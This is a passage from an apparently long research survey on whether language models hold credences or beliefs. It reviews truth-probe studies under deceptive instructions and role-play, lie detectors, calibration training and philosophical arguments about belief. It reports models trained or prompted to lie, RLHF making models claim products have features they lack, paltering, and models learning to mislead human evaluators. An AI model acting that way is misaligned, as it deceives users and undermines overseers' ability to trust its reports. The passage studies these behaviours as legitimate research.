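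The training changed the model's internal representations very little. Guo and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, to compare activations before and after training. At the token where the model states its confidence, the measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. The model's output probabilities changed mainly at that token and hardly at all during the reasoning. By contrast, when the researchers trained the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable, activations in the later layers diverged steadily from those of the original model.

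They infer that the model already had a weak signal of its confidence and that training made its stated confidence follow that signal. Temperature scaling of the original model's stated confidence could not match this, leaving 69.4% of wrong answers on five question sets with confidence above 0.5, compared with 3.2% after the Brier-based training. But kernel alignment mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a small change that matters for confidence. The reward also depends on knowing which answers are right, so the objection about labels also applies to the trained model's calibration.

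Xi and colleagues taught models to report the probe's reading without reinforcement learning. They replaced the confidence levels in a reasoning model's responses with the probe's scores, then fine-tuned the corresponding base model on the edited responses. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85, which they changed to 66. On the three unfamiliar question sets, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Fine-tuning without the replacement gave an ECE of 0.522.

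Labeling each training question with the model's actual accuracy worked less well, giving an ECE of 0.227, even though these labels estimated accuracy better than the probe's scores did. Xi and colleagues think the probe's scores were easier to learn because they depend only on what the activations already encode.

The resulting confidence levels still do not behave entirely like credences. A coherent person's credences in mutually exclusive answers to a question sum to at most 1. The original Qwen3-14B's stated confidences in such answers summed to more than 2 on 33.3% of TriviaQA questions, and the newly trained model's did so on 13.3%.

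## Whether the signal follows the facts, the user or the role being played

People do not usually change their beliefs about the facts when they lie or act in a play. Similarly, if post-training gives a model credences of its own, its truth signal should stay the same when a prompt tells it to lie, when it plays a character, or when a user contradicts it without evidence. If the model still represents what different speakers would say, the signal should change with the speaker. For example, the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis would score high while a chat model played someone who insists it is true, and the score would drop once the role ended.

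Chat models can pass this test in short exchanges if researchers train the probe on the right examples, but they fail it in some longer conversations. Passing is also weaker evidence that a model has credences than it seems, because a model that only imitates liars may still need to represent the facts they lie about.

### Instructed lies

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave chat models factual statements and asked them to answer "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 98% and 16%. Mistral 7B, however, still judged 92% correctly under the deceptive prompt.

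Long and colleagues then trained linear probes on the Llama and Gemma models' activations just before the verdict, to predict the verdict that the prompt called for. The probes did well under all three prompts, and best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers infer that the factual signal is still present when the model is told to lie, and that later layers reverse the answer.

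This may be true, but the probes can't show it, because fact and answer are tied together within each prompt:

| Statement | Honest instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True: "The city of Paris is in France" | Fact: true. Answer: "True" | Fact: true. Answer: "False" |
| False: "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" | Fact: false. Answer: "False" | Fact: false. Answer: "True" |

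Under the honest prompt, the fact and the answer have the same label. Under the deceptive prompt, they have opposite labels, so a probe for the answer is a truth probe with its sign reversed. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, and these probes would succeed whether the activations contained the fact, the planned answer or both. They also write that a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. If so, that boundary follows the answer, since the answer to a true statement changes between the honest and deceptive prompts and the fact does not.

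Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral prompts stayed close. But these averages combine true and false statements, so a deceptive prompt that only swapped the representations of the two would have left the averages over a balanced dataset unchanged. The divergence shows that the model represents the instruction to deceive, but not that its truth signal reverses.

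### Separating the fact from the answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) analyses this confound. It does not discuss Long and colleagues' study, but its argument applies there too. Its experiments use a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

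Suppose that we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. Its training labels would be identical if we called it an answer probe, so it is both. With rivals, the two labels are opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by truth it ranks incorrectly by answer, and therefore

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

An AUROC near zero for truth is also a near-perfect score for predicting the answer, so it doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the truth. To separate the truth from the answer, Jayabahu also trained probes on conversations with allies and rivals together. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit in conversations with rivals, at the final layer.

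| Model | How it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward, but it learned to give every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

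The true bit was therefore still in the activations of models that lied every time. The probe trained on both columns had about twice as many examples, which could explain part of its advantage. It was not just combining the planned answer with the user's identity, because the bit equals the answer for allies and the opposite of the answer for rivals, and no linear combination of answer and identity can express that rule.

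The result also depends on which layer is probed. In the models where the allies-only probe failed at the final layer and for which Jayabahu plotted every layer, the same kind of probe ranked the bit perfectly at some earlier layer. The easiest signal to find in these models seems to follow the fact in the middle of the network and the answer near the output.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule that varied. A probe trained on both columns stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the most striking result.

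The direction that reads the bit best also has little influence on the answer, although under the credence hypothesis the truth signal should help determine what the model says. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding this direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. In the Gemma model that had only an instruction to lie, it moved the share of truthful answers, on trials where the bit was 1, between 0.365 and 0.524. The allies-only direction, which does not separate the fact from the answer, moved that share between 0.161 and 0.929.

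Retraining the probe for each condition can also make the signal appear to move. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts. When a new probe was trained for each prompt, using only conversations with allies, the AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one frozen probe for all the prompts, it ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For the prompt with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly.

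### Historical characters

A model has to invert a fact to lie on command, but it may not have to when playing a character, since it can recite what a Victorian believed without drawing on modern science. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested 15 historical characters, including Darwin, mainly in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. For each character, the researchers used 120 false claims that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

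They set the average false statement at 0 on the probe's scale and the average true one at 1, then measured how far further training moved the period's false beliefs towards 1. To test the model's commitment, they had it assert each claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Further training | Shift in truth score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
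|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses DPO to teach a character's outlook and voice, then fine-tunes the model on descriptions of itself as that character. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice. The researchers tested it with different falsehoods. The 0.28 figure is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the two behavioural figures cover a wider set of topics.

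The SFT result is the clearest evidence of a truth signal that doesn't follow the role being played. The model identified itself as the character in 98% of tests, but its truth score barely changed. It also gave up most of the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in the character's voice. Deference to the user alone doesn't explain this, because the model defended 64.9% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. But it abandoned about a third of those claims when told only that experts disagreed, so backing down is not a reliable sign of disbelief.

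The role had some effect on the signal. For all 15 characters, prompting and SFT both favoured falsehoods the character would have believed over those the character would have rejected. After SFT, the believed falsehoods had an average score of 0.43. SFT had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have started at around 0.38, well above the score for ordinary falsehoods. The probe may therefore have been responding to a claim's plausibility or past popularity before any role-play began.

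The two deeper kinds of training may differ less than the table suggests. The figure of 0.124 comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on bare statements ranked statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56, which the researchers used for emergent misalignment, character training raised the believed falsehoods by 0.201 relative to the rejected ones.

With a retrained probe, character training also seemed to lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected. A frozen probe did not confirm this, which is the discrepancy that Jayabahu warns about. Even so, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. For emergent misalignment, a frozen probe showed shifts at least as large as the retrained one, so that result does not depend on retraining the probe. Some kinds of post-training can evidently move the truth signal, while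 others change only what the model says in character.

The signal was weakly linked to the model's behaviour. After SFT, the model defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

### Characters who deny the facts

That study's main measurements used claims in the user's message. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead used answers that the models had written themselves. They asked three chat models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer or a citizen of the Star Trek universe. This produced 8,916 answers.

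A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the character's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that the flat-earther appeared to say in one case that the Earth is flat and in the other that it is round. They then built three tests in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model gives them a higher probability than right ones.
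- In the character's belief test, the system prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express it.
- In the instruction test, the wrong answer follows a formatting rule and the right one breaks it. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply is either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives AUROCs for five of the ten probes in Llama 3.3 70B. The first two were trained on true and false statements, including negated ones. The fourth comes from *Did you lie?* (2026) and reads the activations while the model answers that question about its previous reply.

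| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
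| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the likelihood test, the first two probes ranked right answers above wrong ones even though the wrong answer was more probable every time. This seems to show that a truth direction in a chat model differs from the probability of the answer, but each question came with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matched the prompt.

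The instruction test casts more doubt on the usual interpretation of truth probes. Probes trained only on true and false statements gave higher scores to wrong answers in the requested brackets than to correct answers in other brackets. In a chat model, the direction these probes found may represent something like "an acceptable reply", which covers both accuracy and obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that this is because post-training teaches models both to be honest and to follow instructions. If so, base models should show a weaker effect, but the study didn't test any.

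They trained the new probe on the same kinds of statements, plus questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. For example, one prompt told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. These examples fill in the deceptive column of the four-cell table, much as Jayabahu's conversations with rivals did, so the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no flat-earthers or astronomers. It shows that a direction learned from simple facts can still separate true answers from false ones when the prompt gives the model a character to play.

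There are probably other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The new probe also consistently did worst on fictional characters, perhaps because their claims are true within the story.

It is also unclear whose view a successful probe recovers. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as false only if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and they removed questions that the assistant got wrong. The facts and the assistant's opinion therefore always agree in their data, so the data can't show which one a probe tracks. The assistant could also be one more character whose views the model predicts.

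A behavioural experiment with one chat model gives this idea some support. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a forum post, describes training Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted as if it believed the claim when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs. A probe that followed the assistant's opinion would give the claim a high score when the model was called Qwen3 and a low score when it was called something else. Testing the probe only on facts that the assistant gets right could not reveal this.

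### Roles that develop over a conversation

Characters introduced by a single prompt are only part of the test. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* measured how a truth signal changes from turn to turn, mainly in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. Its authors presented each question with both possible answers and read the activations at the "Yes" or "No". For each question they took the difference

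$$\phi(\text{question},\text{true answer})-\phi(\text{question},\text{false answer})$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before the squeezing function. The sum over all questions is positive if the signal mostly favours the true answers and negative if it has reversed.

The researchers found that a prompt declaring "opposite day", followed by two example questions with wrong answers, was enough to reverse the output of an ordinary truth probe on unrelated science questions. They suspected that the probe had learned to detect the behaviour expected of the model, which after post-training is normally to answer correctly. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, so that it had to follow the facts under both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

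In longer conversations, the improved probe remained fairly stable on general science questions but reversed on questions about the topic under discussion. In one scripted conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the signal favoured false answers to questions about chakras, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

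In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal swung back and forth as the model took each side. The correct answer is debatable, but the swings show that the signal depended on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. The signal hardly changed after one about a civilisation inside the Sun, so reading a false claim evidently affects the signal less than appearing to have made it.

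These reversals are hard to reconcile with von Klinski and colleagues' results, since both probes were trained on examples in which the prompt demanded wrong answers. The most obvious difference is that von Klinski and colleagues asked a single question after a short prompt, while in the conversations the model committed to a position over several turns. Model size may also matter, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change. Testing von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation would show whether it detects a more stable signal or was only tested on an easier case.

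The researchers interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's underlying beliefs. They may be right, but in that case their probe was not measuring those beliefs when its output reversed.

### Claims made to please a user

In the studies discussed so far, someone asked the model to lie or gave it a role to play. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether RLHF can make a model's claims differ from its beliefs without such a prompt. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth.

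Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulates a marketplace where an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it lacks it, or gives no information about it, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

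| What the prompt said about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, they estimated its belief $p$ that the feature was present. They asked a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of the response. The *Bullshit Index* then measures how loosely claims follow these beliefs:

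$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief when the model claims the feature is present, $\mu_0$ is the average when it claims the feature is absent, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of positive claims. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly, or invert them perfectly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated.

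RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). After RLHF, the models often made positive claims even when their estimated belief in those claims was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF left the models' ability to tell what is true largely intact but made them less likely to report it.

The index can also rise without any indifference to truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds a cut-off. The difference $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is always 0.5, and $\sigma_p$ is about 0.29. If the model makes positive claims 40% of the time, the index is 0.15. Lowering the cut-off until that share reaches 83% raises the index to 0.35, although belief still determines every claim. Those shares match the averages in the marketplace table, so a lower cut-off could account for much of the measured increase. The comparison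 is only rough, because Liang and colleagues calculated the index on a different mix of scenarios.

The belief estimates are also a problem, because they are token probabilities, which RLHF distorts. In the same example, suppose training also sharpened every probability above 0.5 to 1 and every one below it to 0. The index would rise again, from 0.35 to 0.55, even though no claims changed. With other cut-offs, sharpening would lower the index. A probe trained before RLHF and then frozen would give a more independent estimate of belief.

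The rise from 11.8% to 67.9%, which does not depend on the index, is strong evidence that this kind of RLHF can produce false claims about facts stated in the prompt. RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, by 57.8 percentage points. A salesman palters, for example, when he praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. A truth probe would miss misleading replies of this kind because the statements in them are true.

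### What only base models can show

These experiments show a lot about chat models but very little about what post-training changed. Long and colleagues, von Klinski and colleagues and the conversation study did not compare base models with their chat versions. The study of historical characters uses "base" for the unmodified chat model, and Jayabahu uses it for whichever model a training run started from. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF, but their starting models could already act as shopping assistants and had probably received some instruction tuning.

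The exception is Schouten and colleagues' comparison of the two versions of OLMo 7B. After instruction tuning, the signal in the later layers depended more on what the prompt had asserted. This comparison covers only one pair of small models. Representations of sycophantic answers are also further from those of ordinary falsehoods in chat models than in base models, which suggests that post-training also changes how a model represents what it says to please a user.

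Without more such comparisons, we can't credit post-training when a model's internal signal stays stable while its assertions change. Such a signal may not need post-training. In Jayabahu's game, for example, any model that lies reliably to rivals has to track and use the true bit, whether it has credences or is only imitating a liar. As *Did you lie?* warns, different states of belief can produce identical behaviour.

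Characters with their own false beliefs are a better test, because a model can voice a Ptolemaic astronomer without using the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun. In short exchanges, the internal signal in chat models still separates true answers from false ones in that role, which is the best evidence here that the signal does not simply follow the speaker. To test whether post-training caused this, researchers could give a base model a page written by a flat-earther, append true and false sentences one at a time, and apply the same probe before and after each stage of post-training. If the signal followed the flat-earther's beliefs in the base model and the facts in the chat model, post-training would have changed what the signal represents.

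## Whether training for truthfulness gives a model credences of its own

Training for truthfulness might give a model beliefs without changing much inside it, because whether a state is a belief could depend on what the state is for. Hofweber and colleagues defend this view. It explains well why a base model can predict text accurately and still believe nothing, but it applies to chat models only to the extent that their training rewards truth. Reward training can also raise a model's credence, as Hofweber and colleagues measure it, when the model has learned nothing new. A model's choices at different stakes are probably a better guide to its credences. In a study of such choices, some recent models acted much as if they had credences, but the study did not compare base models with chat models.

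### What makes a state a belief

Hofweber and colleagues take for granted that models represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs. Carrying information is not enough. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Their argument has five steps:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other representations are not. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who wrongly believes it does, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen.
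2. The job of a base model's internal states is to help predict the training text. They are defective if they lead to the wrong probabilities for the next token.
3. Falsehood alone therefore does not make a base model's states defective, so none of them are beliefs.
4. Human feedback can reward truthful answers. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness.
5. Those states can acquire truth as their standard of correctness, and so become beliefs.

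The third step applies even if the base model has built a detailed model of the world to predict text. Sometimes a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicts the text best. If most writers say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, representing the habit as harmful can help a base model predict what they write.

On this view, a model could also acquire beliefs without RLHF. Developers could connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it as ours respond to what we see. Training on images is not enough, since a model trained on comic books still can't perceive anything. Developers could also pretrain a model on text they chose for being true. Hofweber and colleagues insist on this deliberate choice because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do, not on what it happens to do.

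This has an odd consequence. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same true sentences in the same order, but one chose the sentences because they were true and the other because they were cheap. The networks end up with the same weights and give the same answers, but only the first is a candidate for having beliefs. That is hard to accept if beliefs are supposed to explain what a model does. It is easier to accept if the question is which outputs count as failures, since that can depend on what the developer intended. Similarly, a clock that runs five minutes fast may be faulty, or its owner may have set it that way to avoid being late.

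The argument also limits what truth probes can show. Du and colleagues found nearly the same truth direction in a base model and its chat version. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, that direction could aid prediction in the base model and be part of a belief in the chat version. A probe measures the state but not its standard of correctness, so successful transfer between the models is evidence neither for nor against their view.

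### Why beliefs should be coherent

If a model's states aim at truth, its confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's denial should sum to one. Hofweber and colleagues base this on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce, in which the inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of their Brier scores. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and 0.6 that it doesn't. Its score is $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$ whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in both cases, and a lower score means greater accuracy. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

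A base model has no such reason to be coherent. Its training text contradicts itself, so a model that predicts this text well may give "yes" a high probability both when asked whether a claim is true and when asked whether it is false.

This makes coherence hard to use as a test of belief, because chat models have been through both kinds of training. When a chat model contradicts itself, it may be failing to aim at the truth, or it may be accurately modelling contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that researchers separate the two explanations by controlling the coherence of the pretraining data.

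*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), which all four of them also worked on, does something like this. The researchers built an artificial world from Wikidata facts in which some properties make others more likely. For example, people who attended a certain architecture school are more likely to be architects. They trained a transformer from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which gave the exact probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign. They then edited single facts in the transformer and compared its new probabilities with those of the Bayesian model.

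The edits generalised poorly to related facts, and the transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from the ideal. But this network had learned only to predict text, so by the standard-of-correctness argument it had no beliefs to revise. The experiment shows that ordinary training does little to produce rational belief revision, but it doesn't show whether training for truthfulness would do better.

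### A credence that rises without evidence

Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's credence by the share of "yes" among its "yes" and "no" answers. They call this measure the Minimal Assent Connection. They do not count "I am quite sure" as a "yes", because researchers might later want to check whether the model's expressions of certainty match its credence. They think the words "yes" and "no" alone may be enough for practical purposes.

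Under this measure, sharpening can raise a model's credence without any new evidence. In the earlier example, a calibrated base model gave an answer a probability of 0.7, and reward training with a weak penalty raised it to 0.99. If the answer is "yes" and the alternative is "no", the credence also rises from 0.7 to 0.99, though such answers are still right only 70% of the time. The expected squared error for the proposition rises from 0.21 to 0.29. So a reward for correct answers, which is about as close to a reward for truth as training gets, has made the credence less accurate.

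One could accept this result, because people also become more confident without new evidence and a definition of credence has to allow for bad credences. But Hofweber and colleagues also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up in light of new evidence, so we can check whether the 0.99 is really a credence.

Suppose we show the model evidence that is four times as likely if the correct answer is "no" as if it is "yes". By Bayes' rule, this divides the odds of "yes" by four. A credence of 0.99 would fall only to 0.96. But if the model's actual credence had stayed at 0.7, the evidence would lower it to 0.37, making "no" the better guess. A model that had learned to give its best guess would then change its answer to "no". The table applies the same reward and penalty as before to that new credence.

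| What the training changed | Probability of "yes" before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The credence itself, which is now 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Only how the model answers, with a credence that is still 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The calculation assumes that training sharpened answers in the same way whether or not the prompt contained such evidence. It also assumes that a language model can have evidence, which Hofweber and colleagues find hard to make sense of because models lack perception. But if nothing counts as evidence for a model, resistance to evidence can't be what makes its beliefs strong. Text in the prompt seems a reasonable substitute for perceptual evidence, since Schouten and colleagues found that relevant premises moved truth-probe scores in the right direction.

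Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their measure captures only *revealed belief*, or belief as shown in a model's answers, so it fails for a model that can lie. Identifying a lie would require a measure of belief that does not depend on what the model says, and they are unsure whether one is possible.

Current lie detectors don't reliably show whether a model believes what it says. *Did you lie?* tested four of them on 13 reasoning models trained for the study to hold hidden beliefs. It verified those beliefs by checking the models' chains of thought. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were simply prompted to lie. A detector that read the chain of thought kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because verifying beliefs this way favoured those that were readable there.

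### Saying yes and thinking yes

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, people online discussed the difference between a credence and the probability of an answer. A graph in OpenAI's report showed that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after post-training. One reader guessed that RLHF was unintentionally teaching the model to lie.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed. If a model assigns an 80% probability to A and 20% to B, its users probably want it to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B one time in five. A helpful person would do the same, and nobody would call her a liar. Christiano argued that for most agents, the probability of saying "yes" differs from the probability they assign to "yes" being correct. Pretrained models are the exception, because their training makes the two coincide.

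Another commenter replied that the two should also coincide after RLHF. On an ordinary yes-or-no question, the commenter argued, the best answer is the true one, so a good reward should depend only on factual accuracy. If the probabilities differ, either the reward is flawed or nobody has asked the model in the right way. The commenter also thought developers would lose something useful if training stopped pushing output probabilities towards calibration.

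Christiano is right about the usual kind of reward, which favours always giving the best guess, even when the reward depends only on the facts. A different reward could make the probabilities match again, as the commenter says, but it would have to score the model's confidence as well as its answer. Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward scores the confidence that the model states in words.

Another comment pointed out that, after post-training, GPT-4 was much better calibrated for probabilities between 10% and 40% than for those between 60% and 90%. Best guesses alone don't explain this, because a model that always gave its best guess would have hardly any probabilities in either range. OpenAI's training must have stopped well short of that point, or affected some questions more than others.

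Christiano also added the qualification that a base model's probabilities may be about the answer that would appear on the internet, which for the knuckle question differs from the correct answer. In a base model, the share of "yes" answers can therefore measure what writers would say, and in a chat model it can measure which reply earns the most reward. Reading the share as a credence assumes that these match what the model takes to be true.

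### Better calibration without belief

Base models usually have better-calibrated answer probabilities, yet according to Hofweber and colleagues, only models with further training, or with special data or senses, have beliefs. These claims are compatible because calibration concerns how well a system does, while the standard of correctness concerns what it is supposed to do. A tide table is very accurate without believing anything, and a gambler's certainty that his luck is about to turn is a belief even though it is badly calibrated.

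But it does follow that how well a model is calibrated is not evidence for or against its having beliefs. The assent measure also has a problem, because it is most accurate in base models, which supposedly have no beliefs to measure, and reward training distorts it in chat models, which might have them.

One option is to look for a chat model's credences in the confidence it states. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. If it is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*, it can give that answer a probability of 0.8, or it can give a probability of 1 to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Someone who looked only at the probability of the album title would think that the model was certain in the second case.

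RLHF may move a model's uncertainty from the first channel to the second, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far this has happened. To find out, researchers would need to know what the model knows and check which channel reflects it. The uncertainty could also be missing from both channels, since chat models are often overconfident in words too, although probes can still recover graded confidence from their activations.

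A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still mislead readers through its wording. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that is 60% confident about the origin of the steam engine but states without qualification that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. The model's internal confidence might be perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't tell from the sentence that there was any doubt. DeVilling therefore distinguishes calibration from humility, which means asserting no more than the evidence supports.

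### Rewarding what raters accept

Step four of the argument assumes that human feedback rewards truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues concede that such feedback may reward only what raters believe, but in their conclusion they still count RLHF among the kinds of training that aim at truthfulness.

DeVilling goes further, arguing that RLHF rewards answers that satisfy raters and is structurally indifferent to whether they are true. Raters prefer fluent, complete and confident answers and mark down replies that admit ignorance, so a model learns to sound as if it knows. Like Liang and colleagues, who proposed the Bullshit Index, DeVilling borrows Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, and argues that a system can produce it without beliefs or intentions. If this is right, post-training moves a model from predicting text to satisfying raters, and neither standard is truth.

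*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data. Some of the evidence it cites is also weaker than its thesis requires. In one study, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to those of doctors, but nobody separately assessed the answers' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the evaluators' preferences conflicted with the facts.

There is more direct evidence that a model can earn reward for answers that are not true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a text or written a correct program, then compared these judgements with the true labels. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but not better at the tasks. The researchers used a standard RLHF procedure and did not set out to produce this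 effect.

Still, the reward depends partly on truth. Raters who know the capital of France will reject a wrong answer, however polite it is. Developers can also tell raters to value honesty and give them time to check answers. GPT-4's large gain on TruthfulQA suggests that some post-training favours true answers over popular ones. The studies of misleading answers used tasks where people had trouble checking the answers.

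Hofweber and colleagues also reply more generally that humans face the same difficulty. Our eyes connect us to how things look and not directly to how they are, but we still have beliefs, as does a pupil whose teacher is sometimes wrong.

The strength of this reply depends on what gives a state its function. Suppose a developer asks raters to reward true answers, but the raters grew up believing the knuckle myth and reward the false one. If function comes from the developer's purpose, the resulting state is supposed to be true, so it is a false belief. If function comes from what the training actually selected, the state is supposed to win approval, and it does. Hofweber and colleagues appeal to purpose when they discuss data chosen for truth and to selection when they discuss RLHF. They say the exact requirements are still unclear, and this is the question that most needs an answer.

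Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids some of the difficulty, because an answer key or a computer program determines the reward and the model doesn't have to persuade a rater. What training selects for then mostly matches its purpose. But checkable tasks cover mathematics and code much better than medicine or history, so a model might acquire beliefs about some subjects and not others.

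### Whether predicting text already requires beliefs

Another objection to the argument is that a base model might already have beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that tracking the truth can help with predicting text, as it helps with acting in the world, so training that rewards only prediction does not rule out beliefs.

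Hofweber and colleagues agree that an accurate picture of the world will often help with prediction. But they argue that usefulness remains the standard for a representation, so a false but useful one would have nothing wrong with it.

But something similar seems to be true of humans. Natural selection favoured true beliefs only as far as they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If human beliefs can still have truth as their standard despite this history, it isn't obvious why pretraining should prevent the same in a model.

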